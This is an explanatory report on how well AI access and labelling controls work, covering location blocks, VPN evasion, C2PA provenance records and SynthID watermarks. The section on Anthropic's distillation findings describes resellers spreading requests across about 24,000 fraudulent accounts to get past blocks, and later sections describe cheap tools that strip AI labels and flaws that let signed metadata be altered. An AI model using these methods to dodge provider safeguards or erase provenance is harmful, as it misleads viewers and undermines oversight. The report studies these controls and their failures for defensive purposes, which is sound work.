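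Often the organisation wants the content to leave, because it has little use for work that benefits nobody outside. If a software company uses a model like Mythos 5 to find a security flaw in its own product, it has to send the fix to every customer, in every country where they use the product. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and use it against customers who haven't installed the update.

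## Measuring how many people get round a location block

Most providers can't limit their service to named people, as a closed deployment does, so they rely on location blocks. How well these work is hard to measure, because a person who gets round a block looks to the provider like a customer in a permitted country. Researchers therefore look for indirect traces, such as searches for VPNs, the amount of code programmers publish, the wording of scientific papers and answers to surveys. All of these pick up some people who didn't get round a block and miss some who did.

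### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority concluded that OpenAI was processing Italians' personal data illegally through ChatGPT. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) reports that ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands. The block was close to an experiment for researchers because it came suddenly and affected Italy but not its neighbours.

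Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They measured how much the output of users in Italy changed after the block, then subtracted the change in the other two countries over the same days. This should cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

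They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The fall was in the chance that a developer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to install, and it occurred only among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a given day, about 2.4% of this group published a release. On Monday 3 and Tuesday 4 April, the Italians' chance was 1.2 percentage points lower than the comparison with Austria and France predicted. Total activity didn't change measurably, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

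About 960 of the Italians had an organisation on their profile, so a drop of 1.2 points over two days amounts to roughly 23 missing releases, counting at most one a day for each developer. With so few missing releases, the estimate is very uncertain. Given the standard error, the true drop could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on output, except that developers closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after the block, possibly because ChatGPT's coding mistakes had been slowing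 them down.

Neither version measures how many people evaded the block. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that output recovered because Italians had found ways round it. But they note in the later paper that Claude and Google's Bard stayed available. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, did too. Output could have recovered in the same way if developers had switched to these tools and nobody had evaded the block.

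#### Searches, Tor and posts on X

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for evasion more directly. They used figures from other EU countries to build a synthetic control, an estimate of how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day of the block, actual searches were 52 points higher than the estimate. The gap averaged about 21 points over the week, and most of the effect had gone within three days.

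This Google data is an index of a topic's share of all searches in a country, scaled to the highest value in the chosen period. It doesn't include the number of searches, so the 52-point rise in Italy's index for VPNs could mean that 5,000 more people searched or that 500,000 did.

Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so they used figures for Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of Italians connecting to Tor directly barely changed, but the number connecting through bridges, which are entry points missing from Tor's public list, rose by nearly a tenth. The economists suggested that Italians chose bridges because they are harder for firewalls to identify. This isn't very convincing, because OpenAI was doing the blocking, and a bridge hides Tor use only from the user's own network operator. OpenAI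 would see the address of Tor's exit computer with or without a bridge.

Bolici and colleagues collected Italian posts about ChatGPT on X, from the week before the block to the week after it, and kept the 15,005 that also contained one of ten keywords. The share of negative posts rose from 34% before the block to 61% during it, then fell to 36% afterwards. The researchers removed duplicates and read 750 posts chosen at random. In 14 of them the writer said they were using a VPN, and in another 17 the writer explained how to use one.

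The 14 posts are just under 2% of the sample, but this is not an estimate of how many Italians got round the block. "VPN" was one of the ten search keywords, so posts about VPNs were more likely to be included. But most people who used a VPN probably didn't post about it. Bolici and colleagues concluded that such bans are likely to be unpopular and ineffective. Their data support the claim about unpopularity, at least among people who post on X, but an unpopular ban can still keep most people out.

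Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, used data from the Open Observatory of Network Interference, whose volunteers run software that tests for internet censorship. Kikuchi found that one count, of "HTTP Invalid Requests" in Italy, fell during the ChatGPT block, and fitted a model with seven hidden states to it. However, Kikuchi wrongly dates the block from 27 March to 11 April, the period covered by Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 data, although ChatGPT stayed blocked until 28 April. More importantly, OpenAI itself withdrew the service, so tests of Italian networks were unlikely to detect the block. The count may have fallen because volunteers ran fewer tests around Easter.

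### Why interest in VPNs doesn't count evaders

If 1,000 more Italians than usual search for a VPN on a Monday, the number who get round a block on ChatGPT could be well below or well above 1,000. Some searchers might lose interest, others might install a VPN but give up when they find that ChatGPT's provider blocks its addresses, and a few might only want to watch foreign television. Other people can reach ChatGPT without searching for a VPN, such as an engineer whose employer already gave her one or a student who borrows a cousin's account in Switzerland.

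Figures from VPN sellers are even weaker evidence. A seller that announces a 400% rise in Italian sign-ups may have gone from 50 a day to 250. It can choose which days to compare and count free trials that people cancel within a week, and it can expect the headline to bring in more customers. A seller that keeps a promise not to record its customers' activity can't know how many of them went to ChatGPT.

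Britain has better figures because its regulator, Ofcom, bought them from a source that doesn't sell VPNs. Since 25 July 2025, pornography sites and some other services have had to check that users in the UK are adults. People can evade these age checks with a VPN, as they can a location block, if a site checks only visitors who appear to be in the UK. According to The Independent (2025), Ofcom put daily VPN users at about 650,000 before that date, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November, by which time about two-thirds of the increase had gone.

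Ofcom gets its figures on VPN usage from the data firm Apptopia, according to its reply to an information request, *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. The supplier estimates usage with models it trains on several sources of data, an Ofcom spokesperson told ISPreview. Ofcom receives totals for each app and no information about individuals, so it can't tell people avoiding an age check from people using a VPN for work. The totals probably leave out VPNs that run on a home router rather than in an app.

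*Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research survey for the British government, gives some idea of how many VPN users use them to get round restrictions. In May 2026, it asked 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 about VPNs and age checks. About a quarter had used a VPN. Of these, 22% said they used it to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, while 30% said they wanted to keep their activity private (they could give several reasons). If adults use VPNs for similar reasons, most of the 900,000 people in the November figure were not evading anything, but that is a large assumption.

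More directly, one child in ten in the survey said they had got round an age check by changing their apparent location, and 24% said they had pretended to be someone else, most often by giving a false date of birth. Most of the children answered on a device that a parent had handed over, so some may not have admitted to doing either.

#### Fewer visits, and visits to other places

Visitor numbers for the blocked or checked services are often a better guide than VPN figures. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) used estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb for about 21,000 adult sites. Daily visits from the UK fell by roughly a third after age checks began. The estimates include people who turn on a VPN at the start of a session but not those who already had one running, so the true fall is probably smaller.

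It is unclear how much of the fall in British visits to pornography sites was real. If large numbers of British users had moved to VPNs, the sites should have seen more visitors who seemed to come from other countries. MediaCat's *No signs Online Safety Act fuelling dark traffic* reports no such increase in unusual foreign traffic. A few hundred thousand people spread over dozens of countries might be hard to notice on sites this large, but the lack of an increase suggests that much of the fall was real. So does a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, in which 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the age checks began.

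Some users went to sites that don't check ages. Ofcom looked at 17 of these and found that traffic to ten had risen, in one case from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of sites in the top 100 with age checks has steadily declined, because sites without checks have become more popular. Several studies found the same pattern after US states passed age-check laws. Researchers first found it in search data, and two studies from 2026 found it in visits to the sites themselves, as Ofcom notes. These studies measure where people went, and a person who goes to another site has no need to hide their location.

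Someone blocked from ChatGPT can likewise switch to another company's chatbot or download an open-weight model. OpenAI will see use fall, and from its point of view the block will have worked. But if a government wanted fewer AI-generated essays or pictures in the country, the block may have achieved nothing.

### Traces of ChatGPT in Chinese preprints

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tried to measure the use of ChatGPT in countries that OpenAI didn't serve by looking at preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve". The researchers took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They ran it on abstracts from the preprint servers arXiv,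 bioRxiv and medRxiv.

By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Users then needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. Bao and colleagues concluded that the restriction had been ineffective in science, and possibly elsewhere. In the abstract of the version published in Quantitative Science Studies in April 2025, they wrote only that such restrictions "appear ineffective" (Price, 2025, *Journal Article*).

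The classifier's mistakes don't explain the gap. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, and on arXiv it made more of these mistakes with papers from countries that later had access. Removing these mistakes would leave the Chinese figure at about a fifth, still far above the other figure.

It is harder to be sure which tool the scientists used, so the researchers looked separately at the weeks from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot. They found no significant difference between countries with and without access, and took this as evidence that the restriction wasn't working. But in those weeks the classifier flagged hardly more abstracts than it had before ChatGPT came out. Few scientists anywhere were using ChatGPT on their abstracts yet, so the results would have been much the same whether the block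 worked perfectly or not at all.

Over the longer period, which runs to March 2024, authors without access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to have a flagged abstract on bioRxiv and medRxiv, and 2.2 points more likely on arXiv. But from the end of August 2023, anyone in China could legally use Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. So for about the last seven months, some Chinese authors may have been using a legal tool that wrote in a similar style. The August 2023 figures largely avoid this problem, which makes them the study's best evidence.

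Demand may also differ between countries, because scientists who aren't fluent in English have more reason to have a machine polish their abstracts. A separate analysis of more than a million papers found that researchers from countries with fewer English speakers were more likely to use AI for writing, according to Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. The share of flagged abstracts was still 2.2 points higher among authors without legal access over the longer period.

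That comparison helps, but it assumes that scientists in China want ChatGPT about as much as scientists in South Korea do, and nobody can observe how much Chinese scientists would have used it without the block. If ChatGPT would otherwise have left traces in 40% of Chinese abstracts, the block cut its use almost in half, even though the classifier still flagged 22%. So the study can't show that the block had no effect.

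If about a fifth of all Chinese preprints had help from ChatGPT, then at least a fifth of the authors who wanted it must have got it, because they can't outnumber all authors. Some may have got it without evading the block, for example by paying a foreign editing company that used ChatGPT. Scientists are also probably better than most people at getting round a block, and more motivated because they need to publish in English, as Bao and colleagues point out. Their data also end before July 2024, when OpenAI took further steps against traffic from countries it doesn't serve.

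### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In the cases so far, the people evading location blocks were mostly individuals, but on 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of evading them on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The purpose was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude.

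MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, with more than 13 million exchanges. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. All three targeted Claude's abilities in areas such as coding, using software tools and reasoning.

The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, which run large networks of accounts and spread the requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a few months. Anthropic would have had little reason to suspect most of the accounts if it looked at them one by one.

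#### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic detected the campaigns mostly from what the accounts asked, and less from where they seemed to be. Hundreds of accounts sent very similar prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One request for a careful data analysis is harmless, but no ordinary user needs that many variations of it. DeepSeek's accounts also synchronized their requests and shared payment methods.

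To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

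Anthropic's post contains no reply from the three companies, and Fortune (2026) reported the matter as Anthropic's allegation. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic hasn't published the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the story, since it supports US limits on the export of advanced chips to China and argues in the same post that distillation on this scale strengthens the case for them. That doesn't make the account wrong, and the details are quite specific, but it relies on the word of one party to the dispute.

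The figures also include only the accounts that Anthropic noticed, and they don't measure how many ordinary people in China use Claude through a VPN. Still, they show that tens of thousands of accounts can get past a block when someone makes a business of getting around it. By the time Anthropic published its findings, other companies already had the 16 million answers. Finding out whether a rival model had learned from them is a separate and difficult job.

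#### What a provider could measure itself

Anthropic could do this because it had the requests, the payment records and the IP addresses. Outside researchers have none of these, so they count Google searches. A regulator that wanted to know how well a block works could ask the provider to measure it from these records.

For example, a chatbot company with 20 million users could pick 2,000 accounts at random and examine each closely for signs that its owner is in a blocked country, such as a payment method from there or an IP address occasionally exposed when a VPN disconnects. If it found 40 such accounts, or 2% of the sample, it could estimate that about 400,000 of its users were getting round the block, give or take 120,000. This would be a minimum, because the check would miss people who hide their location perfectly. The company would also have to count some honest customers as doubtful,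 since a Chinese student in Toronto, for instance, may pay with her parents' card. The check would intrude on the privacy of 2,000 people, most of whom did nothing wrong, but checking all 20 million users would be much worse.

Repeating the exercise every few months would show whether the share was rising. A regulator could also have testers in blocked countries try to open accounts, as reporters did with Grok. Such tests can reveal ways round a block, but not how many people use them.

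### What blocks achieve

The most consistent finding is that location blocks delay people. In Italy, the surge in searches for VPNs lasted about three days, which is probably how long it took people who wanted one to find one. A delay helps if a provider needs time, for instance to fix a dangerous flaw in a new model before many people have used it. It helps much less against someone who plans to keep using the model. Italy's block lasted only four weeks, so it can't show whether people would have tired of their VPNs after six months. Many people in Britain seem to have tired of theirs within four months.

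Blocks also make access more expensive. Bao and colleagues describe a market in accounts, phone numbers and relay services that grew up soon after ChatGPT's release, and the resellers that Anthropic found are a larger version of it. The price probably matters to a student, but it evidently didn't stop MiniMax from holding 13 million exchanges with Claude. A company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself can afford to pay a great deal. People who use a cheap reseller or a careless VPN may also expose their traffic to a stranger, which worried some Italians on X who supported the block.

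Blocks work best on casual users. Research on digital piracy cited by Bao and colleagues found that restrictions seldom eliminate a practice but can deter people who don't care enough to get round them. The fall of up to a third in visits to British adult sites fits this finding, although some of those visitors had only gone elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers, which probably adds to the effect. An Italian who could reach ChatGPT at home in April 2023 may still have gone without it at work.

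How much a provider gains from a location block depends on why it blocks. If it wants to avoid offering an unlicensed service to the general public in a country, stopping most casual users nearly achieves that, and the CJEU's ruling on Anne Frank's diary suggests that a court may accept that some people still get round the block. If it wants to keep its model's abilities from a rival company or a foreign government, stopping casual users doesn't help, and it will learn more from what its users request than from where they are.

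## Attaching signed provenance metadata

If a location block lets a user in, the provider can still attach signed provenance metadata to the file before it leaves the server. This record stays with the file, even in countries the provider doesn't serve, until a person or program removes it. The EU's Transparency Code doesn't name a format for signed metadata, but the IPTC thinks that only C2PA's fits the code's description.

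### One JPEG and its record

Suppose the picture of the flooded station is a JPEG, and the provider signs it before sending it to the user. Under the C2PA (2026) specification, the provider's software first writes statements about the picture, called assertions. One might record that an AI model made it, and another might hold a small preview image. In C2PA's own example, which uses a photograph, one assertion gives the camera's details and GPS position.

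Next the software calculates a hash of the file, leaving out the part where the record will go. A hash is a short string of characters that depends on all the data it is calculated from, so changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. The software adds the hash to the statements, which ties the record to this picture.

The software then lists the statements in what C2PA calls a claim, and signs the claim with the provider's secret key. Only someone who has that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to its owner. The software can also get a signed timestamp from an independent service, so people can still check the signature after the certificate expires. The statements, claim and signature form a manifest, which the software embeds in the JPEG.

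Anyone can make a certificate, so C2PA keeps a trust list of approved certificate authorities. These authorities issue certificates for cameras and software, not for individual photographers.

When a viewer in country B opens the picture in a program that can check manifests, the program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also grades the file on a scale from C2PA's security guidance. The file is well-formed if the program can read the manifest without errors, valid if the signature matches and the certificate is within its dates and not revoked, and trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list. A program shouldn't show viewers the contents of a manifest that fails these checks.

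If the campaigner adds the stranded passengers with an editor that supports C2PA, the editor attaches a second manifest that refers to the first. A viewer can then see that one company's model made the station and another company's software added the people.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the signed parts of the file since, but not that the content is true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether a record is "good" or "bad", and a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged accident. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so this criticism comes from an insider.

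An accurate record can also mislead. In one of the report's scenarios, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make a tiny, irrelevant change. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", viewers may dismiss the whole photograph as fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

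The signature does not restrict where people can use the picture. Companies can add custom statements to a manifest, so the provider could write "not for use in country B". The signature would prove that the provider wrote this, but the picture would still open normally in country B. C2PA does not specify any digital rights management, the technology that stops people from opening or copying files without permission.

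Even the claim that nobody has changed the signed parts is less reliable than it sounds. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested products that C2PA had certified. After someone showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified checking program still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA had made checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect privacy.

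They also changed the GPS position in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the phone left that part of the file outside the hash. The checking program displayed the false location. This weakens the case for using metadata to show where a picture comes from. C2PA allows such exclusions so that photographers can later remove sensitive details.

C2PA expects records with trusted time-stamps to remain checkable indefinitely. But an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 but none in version 2.4, released in April 2026.

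These flaws matter most to people who want to prove that a photograph is genuine. Forgery is less of a problem for a provider that only wants its AI pictures labelled, because few people would forge a record that marks their own picture as artificial. The main problem for such a provider is that records disappear.

### How files lose the record, and how a provider can find it again

C2PA does not prevent the complete removal of a manifest, and re-saving the picture or taking a screenshot is enough to lose it. Social networks also convert uploads into smaller versions, which keep the metadata only if the network copies it across.

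Copying the manifest isn't enough either, because compressing a picture changes its pixels, so the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The network would have to add its own manifest that records the compression and refers back to the provider's. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this.

A provider can prepare for the loss of metadata by keeping a copy of every manifest in a database. If the picture also has a watermark with a reference number, a detector can read the number and look up the stored manifest. Matching the picture's fingerprint is another way to find it. C2PA calls a record recoverable in these ways a durable Content Credential.

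Young and colleagues worked out what such a system could conclude if a provider used all three methods, linked them to one another and did the signing on secure servers. Checking the manifest has three possible results, and checking the watermark and the fingerprint have five each. They counted 60 combinations that could occur after various errors and attacks. Only 20 of the 60 allow high confidence that the file is the one the provider signed, and these come down to two situations. Either the attached manifest passes the check, in which case the other results don't matter, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Applied to copies of the flooded station picture, their scheme gives these results:

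| Copy | What the check finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The file as the provider sent it | A valid manifest and a matching hash | High |
| The same file with only the manifest removed | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash matches | High |
| A copy that a social network has compressed | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match | Low |
| A copy so altered that the watermark is gone | The fingerprint resembles a stored one | Lowest |
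| A copy with no trace left, or a picture nobody ever signed | Nothing | None |

The third row is probably the most common for pictures that people share online. There the system can show only that the picture seems to derive from something the provider made, which is still useful to a fact-checker. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results and give the weaker ones to investigators. They don't think fingerprints can provide high confidence, because a person has to check each result for false matches. For now most files would fall in the last row, since few have signed records. The Microsoft researchers also expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three methods.

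### Tests on social networks

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that its signed Content Credentials named OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a note that read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Viewers had to click to open the video's description to see it.

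One clip can't show how often a platform fails, and not all eight platforms had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had made that promise in 2024. Meta and Pinterest had made it only for images, and Snapchat seems to have had no connection with the standard.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

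Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Results also depended on the device used for uploading.

#### Generators that didn't sign and platforms that didn't look

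A missing label can be the fault of the company that made the image or of the platform that showed it. The IPTC reviewed the March results and found both problems. OpenAI and Google attached C2PA manifests. Meta's AI tool didn't, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The tool instead used the IPTC's Digital Source Type, an older, unsigned tag that states how an image was made.

LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the IPTC tag that Meta uses, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it labelled only OpenAI's and Meta's content. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three generators and scored 67%. LinkedIn would have reached 100% if Meta had signed its images or if LinkedIn had looked for Meta's tag. To do the same, Pinterest needed only to update its software to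 read Google's manifests.

YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI but didn't recognise Meta's tag. It labelled about half of the test material overall, so if the three generators supplied about equal shares, it caught only around half of the content from Google, its parent company. Instagram apparently read Meta's tag and ignored C2PA. If its 105 test images were also split about equally, about 35 came from the tool made by Meta, its parent company, and Instagram labelled fewer than half of them.

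Some generators attach no provenance metadata. According to The Washington Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible mark nor Content Credentials. When metadata is present, platforms don't always show it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

The IPTC recommends that generators attach both the manifest and the tag, so that every platform can read at least one. Attaching both would have raised the scores in March. But Young and colleagues warn platforms against treating unsigned metadata as secure, because anyone can edit it, for instance to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Reading the tag still seems worthwhile, since far more people post AI pictures carelessly than try to pass off genuine ones as AI-generated, but platforms should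 make clear in the label that it is based on an unsigned tag.

### Paying a few yuan to lose the label

In June 2026 the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested files that had been disguised, which Indicator had not done. Its report is titled *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台* (2026), roughly "a few yuan to wipe the watermark off AI images and get past platforms". The reporters generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several social platforms from test accounts for a fictional jewellery brand, without declaring that AI had made them. Every platform added an AI label within ten minutes.

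The reporters then ran the same pictures through tools that promise to remove AI labels. They had bought two on a second-hand marketplace, where most cost between 1 and 10 yuan (less than $2), and paid for membership of an app that does the same. When they uploaded the processed pictures, none of the platforms showed an AI label. Even a picture that had carried a visible "AI-generated" mark passed as a real photograph. Within days the fictional brand had gained several followers, and one person had asked how to buy the earrings.

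The newspaper tested few pictures and didn't name the platforms, so the test provides little evidence about how often such tools work. But the comparison was fair, because the reporters posted the same pictures before and after processing.

Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called the tools a low-grade form of attack and argued that a proper hidden watermark would have survived them. Experts told the newspaper that platforms miss the processed pictures because their first check looks mostly for keywords in the metadata. Examining the pixels of every upload would take a lot of computing power and slow down posting. Platforms also take time to catch up when the sellers update their tools. Another specialist pointed out that China's mandatory labelling standard reserves space in the metadata for security information, which would let a platform notice tampering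 if companies used it.

Selling these tools is illegal in China. On 30 April the country's internet regulator began a four-month campaign that made them a priority target, and the authorities have punished some sellers and tutorial authors. The reporters still found dozens of offers with a simple search.

### Will or technology

Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". He is mostly right about untouched files from large companies. Three platforms labelled all of OpenAI's content in March, so the technology works when both the developer and the platform use it, and Meta could have signed its images as its competitors did. The Chinese platforms labelled every unprocessed picture in the newspaper's test within ten minutes, and none of the five platforms Indicator tested came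 close to that.

There are signs that platforms are becoming more willing to use provenance data. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), though Meta's record shows that a seat on the committee guarantees little. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* describes a more substantial change, because labeling will no longer depend on creators' honesty. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and show it to users, so platforms should score better in Indicator's third audit, if there is one.

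Platforms' willingness alone can't fix the remaining problems. A platform that reads every manifest still finds nothing if the user took a screenshot or paid a few yuan for a tool that strips the manifest, or if the picture came from a model that never signs its output. California also wants providers to make their disclosures "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, but Young and colleagues say that this isn't feasible today. Golaszewski and colleagues found flaws in the standard itself, so a platform that follows the specification inherits them. The Chinese case is partly a matter of willingness, because platforms could examine every upload more closely, but doing so would cost money and make users wait.

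Platforms may also have a good reason not to preserve all metadata. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to journalists anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA, which her distributors require, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software. If it writes these details into her files, every platform that preserves the metadata also preserves her name. C2PA makes identity statements optional and lets people redact sensitive ones, but she has to know that they are there. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) notes that C2PA acknowledges, in its own study of potential harms, that people could lose control over personal information.

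She could remove the whole record before sending the footage. That protects her, but it may make the footage look less trustworthy, since Kaye and Dixon warn that missing C2PA data can itself count against a file. This will matter more as signed records become more common. In October 2026 the British government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its own content to help people recognise what is genuine, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. If viewers learn to expect a signature on official pictures, they may start to doubt a video of police violence filmed on an old phone that can't sign it.

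## Watermarking images, audio and video

A screenshot removes a file's signed record but keeps its watermark, because the watermark is in the pixels. After the US senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital in June 2026, a fake picture of him spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots. The copies still carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which showed that the picture was AI-made, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

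Use of SynthID has grown quickly. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues put the total at more than ten billion items. It had passed 20 billion when Google added a check for the mark to its Gemini app (Richardson, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By May 2026 it was more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, 2026), and in October it was more than 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). These are Google's own counts, and the latest seems to include its partners' output. If the last two totals measure the same thing, generators added the mark to about 570 million items a day between May and October.

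OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, so two of the largest competitors in the field now use the same watermark. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao also use it, according to *SynthID* (2026), a guide by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es. Apple's models will follow "soon", according to Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026). On 7 October, Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for the watermark (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). Fact-checkers can now check for several companies' output with one upload, but the site can't identify images from companies that don't use SynthID.

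### How a mark can be invisible and still readable

A scheme much cruder than Google's shows the principle. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The provider follows a secret pattern to brighten half of them by one level and darken the other half by one level, a change nobody can see. The detector uses the same pattern to add up the brightness of the pixels that should be brighter and subtract the brightness of those that should be darker. In an unmarked picture the light and dark areas mostly cancel out, but in a marked one all 262,144 changes push the total in the same direction. If brightness typically varies by about 50 levels across the picture, the marked total is about ten standard deviations above what chance would produce.

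Suppose the provider wants the picture to carry a 136-bit message. Each bit gets only about 1,900 pixels, and the detector would read it correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Changing each pixel by two levels instead of one raises the accuracy to about 96% but makes the mark easier to see. If someone crops away half of the one-level picture, the accuracy falls from 81% to about 73%. A provider therefore has to trade invisibility, robustness and the number of bits against one another.

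Google replaces the fixed pattern with an encoder network, which adds the mark, and a decoder network, which detects it, and trains the two together. The encoder changes pictures slightly to mark them, and software applies a random edit, such as a crop or a blur, to marked and unmarked pictures. The decoder has to tell which ones carry the mark, and training penalises every mistake. A limit on how much the encoder may change a picture keeps the mark invisible. Google then tests the decoder on unmarked pictures and sets its threshold to get the false positive rate it wants.

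Networks do better than a fixed pattern because the encoder can learn where changes to each picture will be hard to see. Changes are easier to hide in gravel or leaves than in logos, pixel art, black-and-white photographs and smooth gradients, which Gowal and colleagues found the hardest to mark. They mention that a provider can decide not to mark nearly uniform images. That is a sensible engineering choice, but a regulator who wants every output marked would need to know how often a provider skips images.

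Google also trains separately for detecting whether a picture has a mark and for reading the mark's message. This makes sense, because a picture can be too damaged for the decoder to recover the message but still clearly carry a mark.

### What Google required and what it measured

Google adds SynthID after the image is generated, so the same watermark works for all its models, including future ones. A watermark can also be built into the generation process. Gowal and colleagues concede that this can leave image quality unchanged, whereas SynthID always alters the image slightly. They rejected this approach mainly because each model would need its own watermark and detector.

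Adding the mark must also take little computation. Google aims to add only a few percent to the time it takes to generate a picture. Detection has to be even more efficient, since Gowal and colleagues expect social networks and search engines to check most of what people share for marks.

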